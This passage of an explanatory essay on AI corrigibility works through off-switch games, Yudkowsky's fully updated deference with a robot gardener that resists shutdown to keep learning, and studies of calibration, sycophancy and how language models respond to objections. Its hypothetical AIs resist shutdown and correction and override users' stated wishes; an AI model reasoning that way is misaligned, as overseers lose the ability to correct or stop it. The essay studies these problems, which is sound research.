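| Whatever it expected from carrying on | Earns the AI a little | Goes round it | Negative |

The last two rows use a simple form of Armstrong's utility indifference, which calculates the reward once the AI has reached the switch. Whether you win or lose then depends on whether going round it has a trivial advantage or disadvantage. An advantage is quite plausible, since the AI might find a use for the switch's parts or computing power. Carey also considers a reward that makes the AI exactly indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, but then nothing determines what it will do. If you break the tie by having it defer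 to you, it will defer whenever its actions affect the chance of shutdown, and there is little point in letting it decide anything. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

The AI in the example ignores the order to stop because it gives the sign error a probability of zero. An AI that gave it a 10% chance would stop, since a wrong sign would explain the order better than a slip that people make less than 1% of the time. Carey replies that designers would have to assign some probability to every possibility that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. They would have to use approximations, which would also need to be free of bugs.

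Checking the AI's model against what people do can also miss errors. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues for catching faulty models, in which the AI follows orders for a while, tests whether it could have predicted them, and defers permanently if it couldn't. Suppose the AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and treats them as the same action. If people always order the good one, the AI predicts every order correctly and passes the test. Then it starts acting by itself and does the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will ignore all later shutdown orders.

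People mostly need an off switch when something else has already gone wrong, so Carey objects to a switch that works only if the prior, the reward formula and the AI's list of actions are all correct. This is a strong objection to relying on the AI's uncertainty alone, though it doesn't show how often real errors would be ones that no instruction could correct.

### An AI that expects to finish learning

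*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, sets out Yudkowsky's argument against relying on uncertainty. The argument concerns an AI that knows it is unsure what you want. Yudkowsky argues that this AI may resist being switched off because it doesn't expect to stay unsure, even though its uncertainty seems to give it every reason to comply.

He first makes the case for deference as strong as he can, using three possible utility functions. The robot gardener can stand in for his AI. It has an empty plot to fill and thinks you want a lawn, a vegetable bed or a pond, each with probability one third, and it believes that you know which. When it starts laying turf, you run towards its off switch. The robot concludes that you don't want a lawn, which leaves vegetables and a pond at one half each.

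Say a plot filled with what you want is worth 100, and a plot filled with the wrong thing is worth 0. The robot could guess, or it could give half of the plot to each, and either way it expects 50. If it shuts down, you will have to do the work yourself with a spade. You are a much worse gardener than the robot, but you know what you want, so you would produce something worth 60. In Yudkowsky's notation, the AI prefers shutdown if

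$$\tfrac{1}{2} U_2(u) + \tfrac{1}{2} U_3(u) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2} U_2(v_2) + \tfrac{1}{2} U_3(v_3)$$

U₂ and U₃ are the two remaining utility functions, and u is the best result the AI can get while it doesn't know which is right. People would produce v₂ if U₂ were right and v₃ if U₃ were right. In the garden, 50 is less than 60, so the robot shuts down.

This reasoning gets stronger as the number of possibilities grows. With ten equally likely uses for the plot, a guess would be worth only 10 on average, and even a very unskilled gardener who knew the right one would do better. But if only two possibilities remained and you could get a value of only 40 from the plot, the robot would rather split it.

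So far the robot has had to choose between acting on what it knows now and shutting down. Yudkowsky points out that it could also avoid shutdown, find out what you want, and then do that. Suppose it has a probability p of finding out, and splits the plot if it fails. Then it expects

$$100p + 50(1-p) = 50 + 50p$$

The robot expects more than 60 from staying on as long as p, the chance it thinks it has of finding out, is above 20%. If p is 90%, it expects 95, so it has a strong reason to keep you away from the switch.

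This can affect what the robot does before it has learned anything. On Monday it may not know whether you want vegetables or a pond, but if it expects to know by Friday, shutting down on Monday means giving up a garden worth 95 for one worth 60. Yudkowsky told Russell that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, which can be long before it is certain. It can also foresee this and will protect itself in the meantime. If people can predict that an AI will stop deferring once it has all the evidence, a sufficiently capable AI can predict this too and plan for it now.

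In this garden the robot's resistance is good for you, because you get a better pond than you could have dug. Now suppose you wanted a wildflower meadow, which isn't on the robot's list. When you try to switch the robot off, it takes this as a sign that you want vegetables or a pond. It stays on, studies you carefully, and fills the plot with whichever of the two explains your behaviour less badly. It also has a reason to resist if you try to add meadows to its list, because it currently believes that a robot that might plant a meadow would waste the plot.

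Yudkowsky expects real systems to be in this position, because he doubts that any learning rule people can currently state would lead an AI to what people really value. If one did, there would be no need for an off switch. According to Arbital, as of 2017 critics had quickly found a fault in every formal proposal for such a rule.

The garden example understates the case for deference because it assumes that you are left with a spade after you switch off the robot. In practice you would probably repair the robot and switch it on again, and the result might be worth 97. A robot that thought its own learning rule might be faulty could then prefer shutdown even to an outcome worth 95. But a robot that was sure of its rule would expect a changed rule to produce a worse garden for you, so the prospect of repair would give it another reason to stay on.

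Russell objected that staying on to observe is itself an action. If the robot isn't certain you would allow it, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask you first. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he asked what the issue was. Russell is right that the robot should ask if your answer could show that staying on does serious harm. In the garden, your "no" would have to convince it that the harm to you from staying on is greater than 35, the difference between 95 and 60. A robot blocking a railway might easily believe that, but one standing quietly on the lawn would probably suspect that you had misjudged the value of keeping it on.

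### Why the AI cannot simply stay uncertain

Yudkowsky argues that if designers tried to avoid these problems by making an AI that believes it can't find out what you want, they would also remove its reason to defer to you.

The robot gains by shutting down only if you would plant vegetables when you want vegetables and dig a pond when you want a pond. But then the robot can learn which you want by watching you. If it instead believes you would do the same thing either way, such as clearing the stones, watching you would teach it nothing. It would also have no reason to leave the work to you, because it could clear the stones faster itself. So deferring to you is useful only if your behaviour is informative, in which case the AI can learn from it and stop deferring.

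Doubts that no observation could settle wouldn't help either. An AI that can't learn more about its goal would act on the average of its remaining guesses, exactly as if it had one fixed goal.

The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because information can exist and still be hard to get. The robot might have to watch you garden for ten years to learn what you want, or you might act naturally only when it is off. In the numerical example, the robot prefers shutdown if its chance of finding out is below 20%, or if finding out for certain would reduce the payoff by more than 40. An AI can therefore keep deferring for a long time if people are hard to read. But a more capable AI will usually find people easier to read, which weakens this protection.

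People would like an AI to take their reaching for the off switch as a sign that its whole way of learning is faulty and will lead it to the wrong answer even after it has considered all the evidence. Yudkowsky asks why the AI wouldn't simply treat that sign as more evidence. Once it has revised its beliefs, it has no more reason to distrust the new ones than it had the old ones.

Yudkowsky compares an AI that accepts shutdown because of its own flaws to a person facing Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose, Damascus or Aleppo. Leaning towards either city therefore gives you a reason to prefer the other. The AI would similarly have to believe that any conclusion it reached about your values would be wrong, even one that took this belief into account, and that shutting down was the only exception.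 Some decision theories can represent such a situation, but Yudkowsky offers this only as a direction for research.

### Whether a correct AI would need to defer

One reply to Yudkowsky, like Russell's, is that his example gives people's real values a probability of zero. If the prior includes those values, an AI that refuses to shut down because it can serve you better is probably right. If it is wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake, which more capable AIs should make less often. On this view, fully updated deference is really two other problems, misspecification and the effort of keeping an AI's beliefs accurate when developers may gain more by making it effective.

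This holds in the garden example. A robot with a correct list and a correct understanding of your behaviour gets you 95 instead of 60, so it would be odd to want it to shut down. But including the truth in an AI's prior doesn't ensure that the AI will learn it. The AI that gave chocolate a 1% chance never concluded that chocolate was right, because its bias model explained every request. Greater intelligence won't necessarily correct a mistake in the AI's rules for learning what you want, either. Those rules determine what it counts as a mistake, so a more intelligent AI may just follow the wrong rules more accurately.

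Another sceptic, commenting in the discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling, but accepts that uncertainty about a utility function matters only while there is still information to gain about it.

Christiano takes the argument more seriously. Many researchers want corrigibility because they doubt that anyone can write down a procedure that would learn human values correctly, even from unlimited data. They hope that an AI that accepts correction will make such a procedure unnecessary. Christiano thinks fully updated deference is a good argument that uncertainty can't make it unnecessary, because in the long run the AI does whatever its learning procedure leads to. He still thinks uncertainty could help if the long run is far enough away. He also doubts that an AI would kill everyone because of honest uncertainty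 about what people want, since not being killed is one of their more obvious wishes.

This fits Carey's game and the meadow well. In both, the AI goes wrong because of something its designers wrote down before you used it, and its uncertainty about everything else doesn't help. Christiano's point about obvious preferences is reassuring about the worst outcomes, but less so about the many preferences that are neither obvious nor trivial, like whether you want your pear tree cut down.

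Christiano also describes Russell's position as he understood it from a conversation between them. Russell accepts that inferring people's goals may be hard in the limit, but thinks cognitive science may keep up with AI. Researchers would understand human error better as AI systems became more powerful, and would always have a model good enough for the systems of the day. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

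The difficulty with this plan is that somebody has to put each improved model into the AI. An AI that is already running and sure of its old model has the same reason to resist the new one as the gardener had to resist meadows. Russell's plan therefore works best if developers replace their systems often, before any of them can resist, or if each AI allows that its model of human error might also be wrong.

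The most direct challenge is that permanent deference is unreasonable to want. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* explains why engineers want it. They improve a design by testing it, finding problems and fixing them, and an AI that isn't corrigible generally has incentives to interfere. A reader replying to that post argues that fully updated deference is an impossible requirement, because a rational AI would have to let people change its mind forever without ever concluding that they were confused or lying. According to this reader, a good Bayesian would stop deferring only to people who made enough unreasonable demands, so it would keep deferring to people who correct it for good reasons.

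According to the reply, even a fully updated AI could recover from a mistake. Suppose people give it evidence that they want it to shut down, and it had put the odds of seeing that evidence at one in a billion (about 30 bits). It should suspect that the true explanation is missing from its list of possible explanations, and look for new ones.

If a Bayesian AI defers only because you know something it doesn't, it can't reasonably keep deferring once it thinks it knows everything you could tell it. More evidence will correct it only if that evidence surprises it. The AI in the variety example should be surprised, because 67 of your choices would provide about 30 bits of evidence against your being a 90% vanilla person. But Bayes' rule alone won't make it look for a new hypothesis, so its designers would have to add that step. The AI that believes in lasting embarrassment is harder to correct,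 because after your first request for chocolate, further requests don't surprise it. Such an AI may also consider your sensible demands unreasonable, and it decides whether to listen based on its own opinion of them.

All of these people agree that uncertainty gives an AI a reason to accept correction only while it expects to learn from the people correcting it. They also agree that what it does after that depends on whether its prior and its model of humans led it to the truth. Those who are not very worried about fully updated deference mostly expect designers to get the prior and the model close enough to right that an AI that has stopped deferring will be doing what people want. Yudkowsky expects designers to get them badly wrong, and wants an AI that people can still switch off when that happens.

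## What calibrated uncertainty would change

Designers may never get an AI's prior and human model completely right, but they could try to make it no surer than its evidence justifies. *The Off-Switch Game* examines how much this would benefit the AI's users. In its example, a designer builds a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research roughly how much customers value a certain action, and each customer gives the robot an unreliable signal of how good the action would be for them. The designer can make the robot less sure by having it treat these signals as less reliable than they are.

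In the paper's simulations, the customer does best when the robot is exactly as uncertain as a correct use of Bayes' rule would leave it. A more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to let the customer decide, but it is less useful to the customer.

The robot gardener can make either mistake. Felling the pear tree is again worth +1 or −10 to you, and you give the wrong answer 20% of the time. Suppose the evidence really supports 90% confidence that felling is good.

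| Robot's confidence that felling is good | What it does | Average value to you |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Switches itself off | 0 |
| 90% | Asks | 0.52 |
| 99% | Fells the tree without asking | −0.10 |

The robot asks at any confidence between about 71% and 97.6%, and you get the full 0.52 throughout that range, so its confidence doesn't have to be exactly right here.

Too much uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more options. If it has only one action in mind, it can propose it and let you decide, however unsure it is. If it has several, it must also choose which one to propose. Suppose its evidence would lead it to the right action 80% of the time. A robot too unsure to use that evidence has to pick at random, so it proposes the right action half of the time if there are two and a tenth of the time if there are ten. The paper concludes that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct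 and an underconfident one ineffective, and that keeping an AI willing to accept oversight probably gets harder as its decisions become more complex.

Gleave takes a similar view in his comment under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. If an assistant's uncertainty is calibrated, he would rather it ask him only when it is unsure than seek his approval for every minor action.

Some people couldn't correct even a calibrated AI. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 990 love vanilla and 10 love chocolate, and that 30% of the vanilla lovers are too embarrassed to say so and ask for chocolate instead. Then 307 people ask for chocolate, but 297 of them want vanilla. A calibrated ice-cream AI is 96.7% sure that each of the 307 wants vanilla, so it brings vanilla to all of them. The ten who want chocolate can't change this by asking again. Calibration only ensures that there are no more of these people than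 the AI expects.

### Evidence counted more than once

An AI can become overconfident without any strange beliefs about people, just by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose the ice-cream AI starts with even odds and sees you buy vanilla five times. It thinks a vanilla lover is 2.5 times as likely as a chocolate lover to make each purchase. If it treats the purchases as independent, the odds on vanilla become

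$$2.5^5 \approx 97.7$$

which is 99% confidence. But perhaps you placed a weekly order once and the shop has repeated it ever since. In that case you made only one choice, the odds should be 2.5 to 1, and the AI should be 71% sure.

Now you ask for chocolate. The AI thinks chocolate lovers always ask for chocolate and vanilla lovers do so 30% of the time out of embarrassment, so your request multiplies the odds on vanilla by 0.3. Under these same assumptions, an AI that counted five choices is still 96.7% sure you want vanilla, while an AI that counted one drops to 43% and brings you chocolate.

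The designers may not know about the weekly order. If they only suspect that the AI is overconfident in general, they could weaken everything it learns by raising each likelihood to some power below one. With a power of 0.2, the five purchases again give odds of 2.5 to 1. But your request then multiplies the odds by about 0.79 (0.3 to the power 0.2) instead of 0.3, because the AI discounts your words as heavily as the purchases.

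| How the AI counts the evidence | Confidence in vanilla after five purchases | After one request for chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent choices | 99% | 96.7% |
| One choice | 71% | 43% |
| Five choices, all evidence weakened | 71% | 66% |

An AI that is 66% sure has more reason to ask you than one that is 96.7% sure, but it still brings vanilla if it has to decide without asking. When the starting odds are even, raising every likelihood to the same power doesn't change which flavour is more likely, because odds above one stay above one. If the AI treats your requests as independent slips, it will switch to chocolate after your fourth request whether or not the designers have weakened the evidence.

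The lower confidence does help when one mistake is much worse than the other. With the pear tree's stakes, the robot carries on only if it is more than about 91% sure that felling is good, so it would stop at 66% and carry on at 96.7%.

Similar overconfidence appears when researchers combine several AI judges' verdicts on which answer people prefer. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that an uncalibrated Bayesian method assigned at least 90% confidence to its answers on 87% of the items, but only 77.7% of those answers were right. This would happen if the judges shared the same mistakes and the method treated them as independent, although the figures alone don't prove that this is the reason. The researchers largely fixed the problem by adjusting the method's confidence to match its accuracy on labelled examples. The ice-cream AI can't be corrected this way because it has no labelled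 examples.

### Repairs for a wrong model

A commenter under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists the standard remedies for a misspecified model as nonparametric models, "safe Bayes", and including many different models among the hypotheses. (A nonparametric model can become more complicated as data comes in, so its designers don't have to fix its form in advance.)

Some evidence suggests that an AI is more willing to obey when it considers more things a person might care about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do what it thinks the person would prefer. The person chooses among ten actions, cares about ten features of them, and sometimes gives a bad order. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more often than a robot with the correct list, and eventually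 served the person just as well. Robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. A robot that considers more features may see a reason for an order that would otherwise look like a mistake.

A long list of possible explanations for people's behaviour can still leave out the true one, and it gives the AI more ways to find a false one that fits. If the designers also add every possible bias to the list, then by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, no amount of behaviour will narrow down what people want.

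Safe Bayes keeps the list as it is and makes the AI learn from evidence more slowly. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen proposed it in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* after experiments in which a learner wrongly assumed that its data was equally noisy everywhere. As the learner got more data, it put its confidence in increasingly complicated models. Safe Bayes applies an exponent to the likelihood, like the 0.2 above, but learns its value from the data.

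This should help the AI that considered only "90% vanilla" and "90% chocolate", because its predictions kept failing. It is less promising for the AI that believes in lasting embarrassment. After your first request, that AI expects you to ask for chocolate every time, and you do, so a method for detecting poor predictions would detect none. When safe Bayes does reduce the weight of the evidence, it also reduces the weight of your objections.

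Freedman, replying to comments under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, prefers to keep the AI uncertain between several human models, or to find a method that doesn't need one. She thinks that removing every error from a human model is impossible unless we can fully simulate human minds. How much would several models help the ice-cream AI? Suppose it gives probability w to the theory that 30% of vanilla lovers have the lasting bias, and otherwise assumes that everybody says what they like. If it starts out 99% sure of vanilla, your requests can change its decision only if

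$$0.99 \times 0.3\,w < 0.01$$

so w has to be below about 3.4%. An AI that thought the theory was as likely as not would still never bring you chocolate. But if it started out 71% sure, it would switch after one request even if it were certain of the theory. In this example, correcting the exaggerated prior does far more than adding doubt about human psychology.

Milli and colleagues suggest a different safeguard, policy mixing, which depends on how their robot estimates preferences. The robot uses maximum likelihood, which means that it ignores its prior and picks whichever preferences make the person's orders most probable. An ice-cream AI that worked this way would bring chocolate the first time you asked for it, because chocolate lovers ask for chocolate more often than vanilla lovers do. It would also bring chocolate to vanilla lovers who asked for it out of embarrassment. Milli and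 colleagues prove that if people are noisily rational, this robot follows a person's first order whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of the person's preferences would. It also behaves the same if it misjudges how erratic the person is, because that multiplies all its estimates by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. A robot that uses Bayes' rule in full doesn't have this protection.

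In policy mixing, the robot obeys every order for a while, ten orders in the simulations. It checks whether it would have obeyed each order if that had been the only one it ever received. The maximum-likelihood robot would obey any single order that is the best choice under some preferences on its list, so if it would have refused some of the ten, its list is probably missing something and it keeps obeying. Otherwise it begins to act on its own estimate of the person's preferences.

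For example, suppose the AI thinks you care only about the amount of ice cream, and that you want either as much as possible or as little as possible. It offers you no scoops, one scoop or two, and you ask for one. Neither preference explains that choice, so it shows that the AI's list of what you care about is incomplete. In the simulations, robots with incomplete lists did better when they checked for such choices, and robots with complete lists did just as well with the check as without it.

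But the test can miss faults, as Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a robot that can't tell two actions apart. An AI that records both flavours as "ice cream" would pass, and could then bring you vanilla from the eleventh evening on. The test also ends after the initial period, so it would miss anything you only start to care about later. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple test would work for a robot that uses its prior, as the ice-cream AI does. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

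### How well calibrated current models are

The repairs so far are for systems that calculate with an explicit list of hypotheses. Today's language models have no such list, but they assign probabilities to possible answers and can state how confident they are. Researchers can compare these numbers with how often the models are right. They usually measure expected calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 20%.

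Developers train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further on people's preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), models are typically well calibrated before preference training and overconfident after it, whichever method the developers use. Calibration errors after preference training ranged from 14.22% to 20.10%. An extra round of training aimed at calibration reduced them to between 2.39% and 6.51% without making the models perform worse.

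Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several ways to do this on mathematics problems. Models that earned rewards only for correct answers became the most overconfident. Rewards that included the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, generally produced well-calibrated models. If a model is right 70% of the time and states confidence c, its average penalty is

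$$0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2$$

This reaches its minimum of 0.21 at c = 0.7. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly.

The exact form of the penalty matters a lot. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes using the plain gap instead of its square, to discourage models from inflating their confidence. But the same model's average penalty would then be 0.42 for honestly stating 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, which would encourage the overconfidence the penalty is supposed to prevent. The paper also notes that any such penalty requires knowing the right answer, and in open-ended conversation there usually isn't one on record. It suggests using disagreement among separately trained models (an ensemble) instead. That might reveal some uncertainty, but models that learned from the same misleading evidence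 could all agree on the wrong answer.

Reward models are more relevant to the ice-cream problem, because they are the closest thing in these systems to a belief about what people want. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured their calibration on a standard benchmark, where a model judged whether answers were bad, normal or good. The baseline had a calibration error of 26.72%. A model trained to give a probability for each possible quality score had an error of 10.62%, and further training reduced it to 5.18%. Accuracy also rose from about 70% to 91%, so part of the improvement may come from making fewer mistakes. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that more accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated, though not always.

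A reward model can be well calibrated about people in general and still be wrong about a particular person. Suppose it gives every customer a 30% chance of preferring classical music, when the true figure is 20% for the young and 40% for the old. If the two groups are equally large, the model is right on average but wrong about each group. Thies and colleagues define stricter kinds of calibration partly to expose such errors.

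Standard reward modelling makes this worse, according to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), because it treats disagreement between people as noise around one correct preference. Some newer methods try to represent the disagreement instead. Thies and colleagues describe work by Halpern and colleagues, who trained an ensemble of reward models to match how human judges divided. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a single model that produces a distribution of scores for each answer, and finds that the distribution is more likely to have several peaks when people disagree. This is an improvement, but an AI that knows 30% of people dislike an answer still can't tell from that whether a particular user dislikes it.

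The way developers collect preferences can also make people look less reliable than they are. Usually someone has to pick one of two answers, even if they can't say that either is better. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will seem to make mistakes, because they may choose differently the next time they see the same pair. An AI that learned from these choices might put too little weight on what the person says, even though the person was never allowed to answer "I can't compare them".

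### Measuring confidence about what a user wants

Most calibration research tests factual questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) says its results don't cover subjective advice, and warns that a model's stated confidence may be a learned way of speaking rather than a sign of what it is unsure about. A model can also be sure of the facts but unsure what the user wants. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore asks AI agents to rate separately their confidence in the next action and how unclear the request is. The second rating should reach 0.5 if the agent would have to guess at a preference the user probably has but didn't mention.

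A few studies do check predictions about individual people. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested whether language models could predict which items real users would "like". A model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, was right 53.55% of the time. Its average confidence was about 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying its mistakes. Its Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual outcomes, was worse than if it had given a probability of 50% every time.

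*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a system that defers when it is unsure. A language model imitated individual survey participants, answering for them when it was more than 75% confident and otherwise leaving the question to the person. It deferred on 48.9% of the questions. Its own answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. The paper describes this as highly accurate, but an average error doesn't show whether answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

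*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes another method, which tracks how little the AI knows about each user and makes less extreme predictions about users it has seldom observed. In most of the tests, its predictions were better calibrated than those of a standard reward model. The method addresses the fault in the example of the five vanilla purchases, where the AI was too sure because it overestimated how much it had seen of you.

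Good probabilities are useful only if they affect what the AI does. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested eight models on conversations with 250 simulated users in five languages. In their example, a user first says she prefers savoury food, later talks about trying nearby bakeries, and finally admits she has developed a taste for sweet things. An assistant should act on the first remark while nothing contradicts it, check or offer alternatives after the second, and stop recommending savoury food after the third. The researchers based these standards on what people preferred in 500 sample dialogues.

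| State of the user's preference | Suitable when writing a reply | Suitable when choosing from four replies |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly stated and not contradicted | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Revised | 47.9% | 83.5% |

The models could usually recognise a suitable reply, but often didn't write one. Even when the preference was uncertain, 59% of replies mainly acted on what the user had said before. Explaining the possible strategies or supplying the user's preference history didn't eliminate this problem, although training aimed at it helped. Dey and colleagues measured what kind of reply each model gave, not its probabilities, so we can't tell from the results whether the models were overconfident or were suitably unsure but acted as if they weren't.

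*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) found a weak link between models' uncertainty and how often they asked questions in a task where they worked out which piece an instruction referred to. When working from images, all three models asked more often as the uncertainty they reported rose. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the researchers to show that their questions came at the right moments. Designers can build this link in directly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistant that estimates what the user intends and compares the expected value of asking with that of acting, taking into account the chance that the user will correct it afterwards. Like the robot gardener, it will ask too little if its estimates are overconfident.

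### What counts as being right

You can check a weather forecaster's calibration by looking at how often it rained on days when the forecast said 90%. To check the ice-cream AI's, you would need a record of what people really wanted. The AI was 96.7% sure it knew what the 307 people who asked for chocolate wanted. If you take their requests as the record, it was wrong all 307 times and is very overconfident. If you accept its theory of embarrassment, it was right 297 times and is perfectly calibrated.

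The studies of real people settle this by choosing a record of what people said or did, such as likes or survey answers. The AI may consider any such record biased, since someone may "like" a friend's post out of politeness. Researchers who simulate users avoid the problem because they decide what the users want. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), for example, compares language models with an ideal Bayesian assistant on a task where the assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. But to calculate what the ideal assistant should believe, researchers first have to assume how people's choices depend on their preferences, and the ice-cream AI may be wrong about that relationship.

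*Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues that matching probabilities to an objective standard means less when a system recommends things to people, because tastes are subjective and there is little data on each person. But this argument overstates the problem for some objections. If an AI thinks you object only because you have a fact wrong, it can state how likely you are to withdraw the objection once you know the fact, and then tell you the fact. Over many such cases, anyone could compare the AI's stated probabilities with how often people withdrew their objections.

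This doesn't work for a bias that the person would also deny. You could ask the 307 people again a week later, in private, and use those answers as the record. Somebody would have to decide beforehand that private answers count, because you can't tell from behaviour alone when people are being honest. Even then, if most still said chocolate, an AI that was sure enough of its theory could conclude that the embarrassment lasts longer than it had thought.

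## What present AI systems do when a user objects

When you object to something a language model has said or done, you may mean that it has a fact wrong, that it is doing a job badly, or that it has misunderstood what you want. The right response depends on which you mean. If you insist that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model should keep saying that it is Canberra. If you say you wanted chocolate, the model has much less reason to argue, because you know your own tastes better than it does. A complaint about a job can involve both facts and preferences. You may be right that a program isn't what you asked for but wrong about why it crashes.

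The ice-cream AI is wrong about what a person wants. Most studies of how language models respond to objections test them on facts or programs instead, probably because those are easier to check than wishes.

### When the user disputes a fact

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how language models respond to contrary advice. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then showed it a response from an invented second model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. They also told it how accurate the second model was, from 50% (chance) to 100%, and varied whether it could see its first answer or only "xx" in its place. The main model tested, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 versions of the experiment.

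| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all advice combined | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Changed its answer after contrary advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Excess confidence in first answer, no advice | 21 points | 0 points |
| Excess confidence in first answer, contrary advice | 9 points | −30 points |

The last two rows compare the model's confidence in its first answer with what Bayes' rule would give. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 points, although the answer added no new information. The mistake resembles counting one ice-cream order five times, because the model treats its answer as further evidence for itself. The model wasn't just copying what it saw. In a separate test with odd and even numbers, the researchers sometimes swapped its correct first answer for a wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the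 time, but changed its own answer only 8.8% of the time.

The model also gave contrary advice too much weight. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

so the model should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. A shift that large would take it from 80% to 37%, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with it had only about 1.1 times the proper effect.

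With two options, an ideal reasoner switches only if it is less sure of its answer than the adviser is accurate. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the strangest. An adviser no better than a coin toss provides no information, yet Gemma usually deferred to it even when Gemma's confidence in its own answer was 70% or 75%.

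These thresholds come from trials with the first answer hidden. In an ordinary conversation the earlier answer is visible, and the two errors partly cancel out. After contrary advice, Gemma was on average only 9 points too confident in a visible answer, but this doesn't mean it weighed the advice well. Fixing only one of the errors could make its responses worse, since nothing would offset the other.

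Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency to keep a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, both now old models. More recent work suggests that the tendency persists. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six recent open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence considerably. So if you object by proposing a different answer, the model may have less confidence in it just because it came from you. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from psychology experiments and found that they may judge their earlier choices too favourably.

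Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, finds that the confidence a model puts into words mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers are a better guide to whether it is right than what it says when a user objects and asks how sure it is.

### Why giving in is not the same as listening

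Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear, for example by giving in to pushback whether or not the user has a point. Like a model that ignores objections, a sycophantic model doesn't treat them as evidence.

Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 two-option questions right, and you object to all 20 wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. The model ends up with 80 right answers whether it never gives in or always does, because always giving in corrects 20 answers and spoils 20 others. To do better, it has to give in more often when it is wrong than when it is right. It could do this by giving in more readily on answers it was less sure of, or when you give a good reason.

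You can't learn much from a sycophantic model's agreement either. If it would agree with you whether or not you were right, its agreement is no evidence that you are.

When you are telling a model what you want, though, one that readily gives in will usually get things right. Training a model to resist correction about latitudes could therefore do harm if it also learned to resist correction about which ice cream you want. The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because all its questions have factual answers.

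### When the user objects to how a task is going

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs from developers who agreed to share their sessions with AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own. The researchers first released the data in April 2026, and by September it covered almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed back against its work in 45.7% of their prompts and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask them a question in only about 3% of turns. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September.

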